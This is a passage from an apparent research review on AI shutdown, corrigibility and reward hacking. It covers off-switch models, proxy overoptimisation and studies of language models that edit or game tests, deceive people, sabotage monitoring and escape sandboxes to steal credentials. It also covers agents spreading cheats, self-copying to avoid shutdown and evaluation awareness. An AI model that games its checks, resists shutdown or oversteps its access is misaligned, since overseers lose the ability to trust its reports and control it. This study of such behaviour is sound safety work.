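| Action | Facts in a short run | Facts in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 50% | 7.5 |
| Disable the button | 4 | 9 | 99% | 8.95 |

An ordinary maximiser disables the shutdown button, but an agent that compares the actions separately for each run length does not, because disabling it would leave the agent with one fewer fact whether the run is short or long.

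Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind in small grid games, where the agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. Thorstad reports that the agents learned to choose short and long games almost equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

The main objection, which Thorstad makes, is that such agents perform badly whenever lasting longer would be useful. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 1,000, an agent that chooses each half the time collects 500.5 coins on average. It still gets the highest possible score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare it only with the best play for each length. They acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

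If "disable the button" in the table is changed to "recharge the battery" and the numbers stay the same, the agent would refuse to recharge. Designers could have someone else charge it, but they cannot remove the problem in general, since the agent ignores the button only because it ignores the benefits of a longer run.

### Ranked scores and shutdown as a goal

Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no single reward function can make reward-maximising agents corrigible in every environment with three features. The agent can shut down and receive a reward of 0 for ever, it can tamper with its reward to make it higher than anything it could earn honestly, and it receives positive reward even in some catastrophic states.

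Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never compensate for a failure to defer.

In the off-switch game, suppose the agent gets a deference score of +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off. Deference has a weight of 100, and the task score, which ranges from −20 to 20, has a weight of 1. Waiting then gains 200 points over acting, while the task can offset at most 40, so the agent waits even at a probability of 0.999, however often the person errs. Limiting the task score avoids the difficulty with Byrnes's mixed preferences, where a high enough traffic score could outweigh any fixed weight on control.

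When the agent's confidence is 0.999 and the person errs 5% of the time, this obedience leaves people 0.48 worse off if that confidence is justified, but 1.45 better off if the true probability is 0.9. Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information can make an ordinary agent less willing to wait, an odd result that this obedience avoids.

A corrigible agent can still do harm if the person approves harmful actions, and Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. People are guaranteed to benefit only if they are vigilant, meaning they switch the agent off whenever they should expect its action to be worse than shutdown. Experiments on human approval and correction can test how vigilant people are.

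Developers would also have to train the scores, and each score would be a proxy for what it is meant to measure. Nayebi's bound on the chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors in the scores and in the agent's planning. But the theorem on truthfulness covers messages in a small formal language, in which every sentence is either true or false, and ordinary English is much harder to score. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a hacked agent will ever violate corrigibility, but checking its behaviour over a limited period is feasible.

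*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Thornley by making shutdown the agent's goal. Developers keep the agent in an inner sandbox, a closed computing environment, inside a stronger outer one. An agent capable of escaping the inner sandbox would press its shutdown button at once, before it became capable enough to escape the outer one. The paper's informal theorem is that developers would then never create a dangerous agent, assuming that they anticipate every dangerous capability, that capabilities do not jump suddenly, that the agent actually pursues shutdown, and that people treat the shutdown as a warning and do not press ahead.

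All these models start from an agent whose preferences the designers have already chosen. Astral Codex Ten notes that training a neural network offers no obvious place to insert uncertainty about human values, and the other preferences face much the same difficulty. Russell replied that future systems might combine neural networks with parts that people can program directly. If developers could install the preferences, the models would still demand different things:

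| Model | What people need to know | What it assumes about the planner | What breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-switch game | Whether a proposed action is good, with few errors | It wants what people want, is unsure what that is, and has a sound prior | Misleading answers, or unjustified confidence |
| Indifference | When to press the button | It expects equal utility from a press and no press | Any cost of repairing the button or giving one to a successor |
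| Preferences only between runs of equal length | When to press the button | It compares actions separately for each length | Tasks that require it to keep itself running |
| Nayebi's ranked scores | When to veto, and how to score deference, truth and side effects | It maximises the weighted scores, and its task score is limited | Badly learned scores, tampering, or approval of harmful actions |
| Shutdown as a goal | Which capabilities are dangerous | It seeks shutdown as soon as it can | A sudden jump in capability, or people who ignore the warning |

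## Experiments on training against a proxy

In practice, designers train an agent on a score and then find out how it behaves, whatever preferences they might want it to have. To test whether stronger search widens the gap between a proxy and true utility, researchers can therefore maximise one score and separately measure another that is closer to what people want.

### Abrupt failures in simulators

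Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulators: road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies for these tasks. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of many sizes by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and then scored the networks on both the proxy and the true reward.

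In one traffic task, the agent controls a few of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward depends on average commute time, but the proxy uses average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The highway cars, which outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose while the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck. The city's traffic planner did much the same when it closed the ramps.

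The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies as the networks grew. For four of those five, it dropped suddenly at a certain network size, so results from smaller networks could not be used to predict the drop. Most of the failing proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, so a positive correlation offered little protection. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of their three detectors performed near chance on at least one task.

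With the other four proxies, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training could. One of the two Riverraid proxies gave too little weight to smooth flying. The proxy reward and the true reward rose together at first, but further training lowered the true reward. The other Riverraid proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Greater capability mostly helped in this case, because larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

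### Where the decline begins

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the large model's rating of the answers, which they call the gold score.

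One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The KL divergence from the original model is then

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

and the distance d is the square root of this. The average gold score closely followed the curve

R = d · (α − β · d),

where α is the initial gain per unit of distance and β determines how fast further optimisation erodes it. Both numbers depend on the proxy. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. For the best of 1,000 answers, the divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43 and the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.61) = 0.95. Other values of n give:

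| Answers compared | Distance | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, the result improves until about 147 answers are compared, then gets worse, and at 24 million the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For their other method, reinforcement learning, the curve is d · (α − β · log d), which bends down more slowly.

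Larger proxies lowered β, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalizing KL divergence helped no more than stopping early would have. Independent, normally distributed errors like those in the optimizer's curse would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it, so they can't explain the decline on their own. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answers.

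Individual questions follow the curve poorly. When the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer the proxy rated highest out of 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which the proxy rated much higher than the sponge and the gold model rated much lower, at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, even though a sponge is the riddle's usual answer. The gold score is therefore a proxy too, and these experiments can't reveal mistakes that the proxy and the gold model share.

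*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for this curve in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much preference data raises the peak. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

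√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designers allow. K should therefore grow only as fast as log M. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peaks fitted √log M well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling what 1,000 comparisons achieve would take a trillion. For the smallest proxies, log M fits about equally well, and by that rule a million would be enough. More data pays off slowly on either curve, and designers still have to stop at the right point.

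### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Designers can also limit how far a system moves from ordinary behaviour, as the theorems on restricting search suggest. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared ways of doing so. It starts from a base policy, such as a model of human driving, and requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. It counts optimising the proxy as reward hacking only if the agent then earns less true reward than the base policy does.

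Developers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence between the new and the old distribution of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues change this in two ways. First, they compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. In the insulin simulator, an agent can give slightly less insulin each time, so that every dose looks normal while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Second, they replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence,

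Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1,

where Q is the base distribution and P the new one. This addresses the weakness that Kwa and colleagues found in the KL penalty. The policy that occasionally produced outputs with enormous errors had a KL divergence of only about 0.0003, but its χ² divergence is about 100 million, compared with about 49 for choosing the best of 100 outputs.

The table gives the median true reward in each of the five environments. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

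| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, usual KL penalty | Proxy, new χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

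Every agent did much worse than the base policy without a penalty, but better than it with the new penalty. In the traffic and insulin simulators, the agents with the new penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic simulator they achieved about a ninth of it, presumably because good policies there are unlike the base policy.

These figures are somewhat better than a designer should expect in practice, because they come from the penalty strength that gave the most true reward. A designer who could measure true reward would have little need for a proxy. The designer could instead calculate a penalty strength from the theory, but that requires knowing how well the proxy correlates with the true reward.

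Researchers can also disagree about which reward is the true one. In the insulin task, Laidlaw and colleagues treated the patient's health as the true reward and used a proxy that prioritised saving money. Pan and colleagues did the reverse, so one of their five failures is an agent that protected a patient's health but spent too much money. For the chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the true reward because their stand-in for it was another reward model, which an agent could exploit with enough optimisation.

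### Tests that only a cheat can pass

For a language model that writes software, the proxy is often a set of automated tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require 3 when the correct answer was 2. They told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model could pass the altered tests only by disobeying.

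OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks that involved repairing real software with many files, but only 2.9% of those that involved writing a single function. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the answer needed to pass, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

Several changes reduced the cheating:

- **Stricter instructions.** On single functions with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and report flawed tests cut its rate from 92% to 1%. OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85% to 33%.
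- **A way out.** On the software repairs with contradictory tests, letting the models flag a task for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.
- **Less access.** Hiding the tests nearly ended the cheating but also made honest work worse. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance but stopped only the editing.

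Instructions do not always work so well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, reproduces results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In METR's test, adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate of reward hacking at 80%, and when the prompt asked for only the methods that the designer intended, the rate was 95%. Zhong and colleagues' strictest prompt may have worked better because it gave the model something else to do.

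Zhong and colleagues also had Claude models read the transcripts and look for cheating. The Claude models caught 86–89% of it on single functions but only 42–65% on the larger repairs, where some of the tested models passed off a cheat as backward compatibility.

These rates do not estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest program can usually pass the tests. A low rate can mean that a model tried to cheat and failed. The harm was limited to wrong code in a test environment, which fits Marklund and colleagues' remark that most known examples of reward hacking are benign.

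### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic tested whether learning to reward hack changes how a model behaves elsewhere. It trained models on coding tasks, taken from its production training, that they could pass by cheating. According to Rogero, models that learned to cheat became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

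Inoculation prompting worked better. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is following instructions instead of learning to break them. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when models began to hack, but not in training runs where they never learned to. Models with inoculation prompts hacked but scored about as well on alignment as models that never learned to hack. *Shallow Beliefs* also tried to get this effect by first training a model on documents that describe hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then professed that belief even under hostile questioning, but the belief did not protect it from misalignment.

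In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulations based on real security incidents, the model broke out of its closed test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The version from before this training made no unauthorised attacks.

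However, the model behaved well when it had no clear grader to satisfy. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Its misbehaviour was severe but narrower than in the 2025 study. Comparing the model with its earlier version cannot separate the effects of learning to cheat from those of so much extra training, although the non-hacking runs in *Shallow Beliefs* suggest that the cheating matters.

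Results from outside Anthropic are weaker. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found only some of the effect. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to hack and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar tasks, but did not become more broadly misaligned. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers had difficulty producing the hacking at all. Reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit elicited less than they had expected, possibly because the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily. Reward hacking can therefore lead to wider misbehaviour, but whether it does depends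 on the model and the training.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model can also learn to cheat without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, and their instructions forbade cheating to pass it. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the agents could learn only from what they read.

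Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a single sentence in the team's instructions, stating that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

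When the record contained a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then kept the cheat the same but added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record went on to cheat. Agents seem to treat the label as permission, but the cheat also shows them how to pass the faulty test, which no correct program could do.

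Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheating agent in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

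Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment with teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they saw a cheat and no warning, 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

The habit of cheating lasted within a conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem and a new, empty record. On this problem, 70% of agents cheated if their first record had contained an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they measure how cheating spreads better than how often it starts.

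### Whether greater capability makes it worse

Pan and colleagues' larger agents often exploited a faulty proxy that smaller ones did not. Gao and colleagues found no such trend when they optimised language models of only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against a single proxy. The larger model started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as wide.

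Comparisons of commercial models disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, except that newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero's review of work up to September 2026 includes a report by Cursor, a maker of coding tools, that found the same general trend except in OpenAI's GPT models. On SpecBench, a set of long coding tasks, more capable models cheated less. But on METR's software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up.

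The exceptions differ, which suggests that training and the choice of task matter at least as much as ability. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so it clearly understood the problem. All the OpenAI models in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

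Capability more clearly affects how models cheat. Rogero contrasts early agents, such as one that steered a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing a race, with recent models that track down answer keys and break into the systems that hold them. Weaker models could not have done this however they were trained. Rogero also describes a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which some models that did not hack the standard tasks did hack harder versions of them.

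In a September 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models, which it suspects is due to better training environments. But Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter, and they found their own model's misalignment very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. To separate the effects of ability and training, researchers would have to train models of different ability in the same way on the same hackable tasks. Pan and colleagues did this in 2022, but with networks far smaller than today's language models.

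## Experiments on goals and instrumental behaviour in language models

The argument's fourth premise concerns goals that would be useful in almost any task, such as survival and influence. A model that cheats on a programming test may have no such goals, only the goal of passing. Researchers have looked for these goals in language models in two ways. Some ask models to choose between outcomes and check whether the answers form a consistent ranking, as a planner's would. Others give models tasks in which deceiving people or avoiding shutdown would help, and count how often the models do either.

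### Choosing between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The researchers asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options.

They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Every outcome o gets a utility that varies from one question to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

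Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If μ is 1.0 for x and 0.2 for y, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 79% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best match the observed choices. If the result also predicts choices that were not part of the fitting, the model's preferences are close to a single ranking.

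More capable models were more consistent. Their preferences were firmer, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. They were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The value that more capable models put on a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected-utility theory requires.

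The choices OpenAI's GPT-4o made implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones, although its answer to a direct question may be that it has no such preference.

A model could give consistent answers without having any stake in the outcomes. If it predicted how desirable most people would find each outcome, its ranking would also have few cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have similar rankings, which they suspect comes from overlapping training text. That fits this explanation. The rankings are also easy to change. After extra training, a small Llama model agreed with a simulated citizens' assembly on 91% of choices, up from 73%.

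### Finer distinctions

If the rankings reflect stable values, they should not depend on how researchers word the question. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when they translated or rephrased the questions, added typing errors, or placed the questions after long software logs. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because counting such pairs as ties improved the predictions.

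Correlation is a weak test when the outcomes differ so much. Almost any ranking will put a kayak above an asteroid impact, so many close comparisons could flip without changing the correlation much. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested closer comparisons. They turned 100 of the outcomes into ladders, each with seven versions from least to most desirable. A ladder about free speech, for instance, might run from strict censorship to firm legal protection. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. If a model's values are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often against the same alternative.

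Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed this test. When two versions from the same sequence were compared directly, the models chose the better one 97% of the time, so they could tell which was better. But a model that preferred the fifth version to the fourth might still choose the fourth more often than the fifth when each was compared with some other outcome.

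The test is strict, since a single small dip fails the whole sequence. If the six steps in a sequence were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that each step held about 92% of the time. But a model unaffected by the ladder also passes, because its sequence is flat. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80%, but only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically reliable trend, so at least 22% passed without one.

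Larger models did not reliably do better. The table gives pass rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, from smallest to largest:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60%. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from 80% to 71%.

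These results do not refute the earlier trend. *Utility Engineering* tested models as small as half a billion parameters, and the smallest may have struggled to understand the questions. Consistency could rise steeply with capability until models reach the level of a competent chatbot, and then depend on other factors.

Inconsistent answers also matter when a language model supplies a planner's score. Some agents use a model to estimate how much a person would pay for various items, fit a utility function to the estimates and act on it. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, report that no single utility function reproduces such estimates faithfully. For example, if a model estimates that a user would pay $50 for one lamp and $30 for another, it should also estimate that the user would pay $20 to swap the second for the first. If it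 estimates $35 instead, the agent's score will depend on which question its designers happened to ask.

### Whether models act on their rankings

To test whether models use their rankings to make decisions, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many options, but naming a favourite is similar to choosing between two options.

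Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven newer models would do better work for an outcome they ranked highly. They first repeated the forced choices, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the held-out answers. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two texts without seeing the promises.

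Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt, to find out whether the models could write better or worse texts and whether the judges would notice:

| Prompts compared | How often the first produced the better text |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 77% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 41% |

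The 95% confidence interval for the first comparison runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of the ranking is much smaller than the effect of a plea for effort. The models had room to improve, and the judges could detect improvement. The models might have tried equally hard for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes because many of the low-ranked ones were still good, such as saving lives in a country the model ranked low. But offering a high-ranked outcome did not produce better work than offering nothing.

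The models may have doubted that any sponsor existed. But they wrote worse texts when the promised outcome was harmful, so the promise had some effect. However, developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes Zhou and Ackerman chose, and that training may have affected the writing directly. These results support Thorstad's distinction between what would serve an agent's goals and what the agent will pursue. They do not rule out that a model's ranking affects its choice of plan, because each model had only one task and could vary only how well it did it.

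### Instrumental goals in words and in action

Some of the models' stated preferences fit the thesis of instrumental convergence. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which one of two starting situations is more likely to lead to a good result. For example, working hard makes promotion more likely. In more capable models, the value placed on a starting situation more closely matched the value placed on its likely results. The match was poor when the researchers assumed unrealistic odds, such as hard work making promotion less likely, so the close match under realistic odds was not simply a result of flexible fitting.

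More capable models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model's dislike of having its values changed does not show that it would resist the change. More capable models were more averse to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. Models moderately preferred outcomes that gave an AI other kinds of power, but this preference did not grow with capability.

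InstrumentalEval, a benchmark by He and colleagues, tests for instrumental reasoning in longer answers. Its 76 tasks cover six themes: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. A second model checks each answer for such reasoning.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used InstrumentalEval to test whether reinforcement learning makes this reasoning more common. It tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from different stages of training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

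| Version of the model | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After further training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Preference training raised the rate, and reinforcement learning eventually brought it below its starting level. Testing only the first and last versions would have missed the rise. Byrnes expects this kind of reinforcement learning to make models more ruthless, but it did not do so in this model, at least in what the model wrote about these scenarios.

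The fall is better established than the peak. Between the first and final versions, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger OLMo model with 32 billion parameters, from 35.5% to 22.4%. But at step 200, a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers, compared with 88% for the final version. Alparslan and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If later versions reasoned for longer before answering, more of their answers could have been cut short, which could account for some of the fall.

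*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured what models did rather than what they said. It gave ten models realistic, low-stakes tasks at a computer terminal, where breaking an instruction could be useful for some goals. Programs then checked what the model had changed on the computer. In 1,680 runs, most models broke instructions in this way, but rarely.

Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 66% of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 85%. If every model did the same number of runs, each of the two Gemini models was on average about eight times as likely as the other models to produce a case. A general tendency towards instrumental goals should appear in many tasks and models. This concentration looks more like a set of habits specific to certain models and tasks, unless those three tasks were the only ones in which breaking the rules was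 worth the effort.

### Four explanations

Alparslan and colleagues note that language models can also produce reasoning that justifies deception or resists shutdown. Such behaviour has several possible causes. Suppose the city's traffic agent reads in an email that the council will switch it off on Friday, then copies itself to another server.

| Explanation | Why the agent copies itself | Result that would favour the explanation |
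| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental reasoning | It predicts that journeys will get longer once it is off | It makes no copy if a replacement would do the job equally well |
| Role-play | It treats the email as a scene and plays a scheming AI | It makes copies in dramatic scenes but not in dull ones with the same incentives |
| Ambiguous instructions | Nobody has told it that shutdown takes priority over the task | It makes no copy once its instructions say so plainly |
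| Imitation of stories | Its training text includes many tales of machines that escape | It makes copies even when they are useless, and less often if developers remove the tales from its training text |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model might learn instrumental reasoning from stories, for instance, or play a role because its instructions left room for one. If clear instructions stop the copying, the model may still have been reasoning instrumentally, because a planner that values both short journeys and obedience would also stop. A more informative experiment would keep the instructions clear and vary how useful the forbidden action is.

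Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied both, along with the stakes, the monitoring, the agent's permissions and whether an honest route to the goal was blocked. They kept the tasks realistic and the stakes low to leave less room for role-play. Most models still broke instructions occasionally, which suggests that a dramatic setting doesn't fully explain the behaviour. It may still explain much of the behaviour in experiments with more dramatic scenarios.

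Alparslan and colleagues labelled each prompt given to OLMo by whether it sounded harmful, served a social good or presented people as obstacles. If sinister wording had led the model to play a villain, these labels should have predicted its scores well, but they explained only about 15% of the variation. Removing a pattern linked to harmful wording also left the difference between the first and final versions unchanged. These results are evidence against one kind of role-play, though the model could have treated all 76 scenarios as fiction.

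*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) proposes a measure of how much instructions affect instrumental behaviour. Researchers add one of two short endings to each prompt. One encourages the model to preserve its ability to act, and the other forbids deception, self-copying and resistance to shutdown. The measure is the difference between the two endings in how often the model's answers show instrumental behaviour. A large difference would mean that a sentence or two can largely control the behaviour, which would help both careful designers and malicious users. The measure does not show how the model behaves without either ending.

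### Models that suspect a test

Role-play becomes harder to rule out as models get better at recognising experiments. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts of its behaviour, and an AI judge scored them for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. Scores reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

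A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias an experiment in either direction. The model will look safer than it is if the suspicion makes it behave well, and may look more dangerous than it is if it behaves badly because it thinks no real person can get hurt. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but cheema objects that the company reports almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

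In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree in their accounts of the incident about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated.

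*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A sincere belief that the victims were simulated therefore cannot explain all the attacks. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

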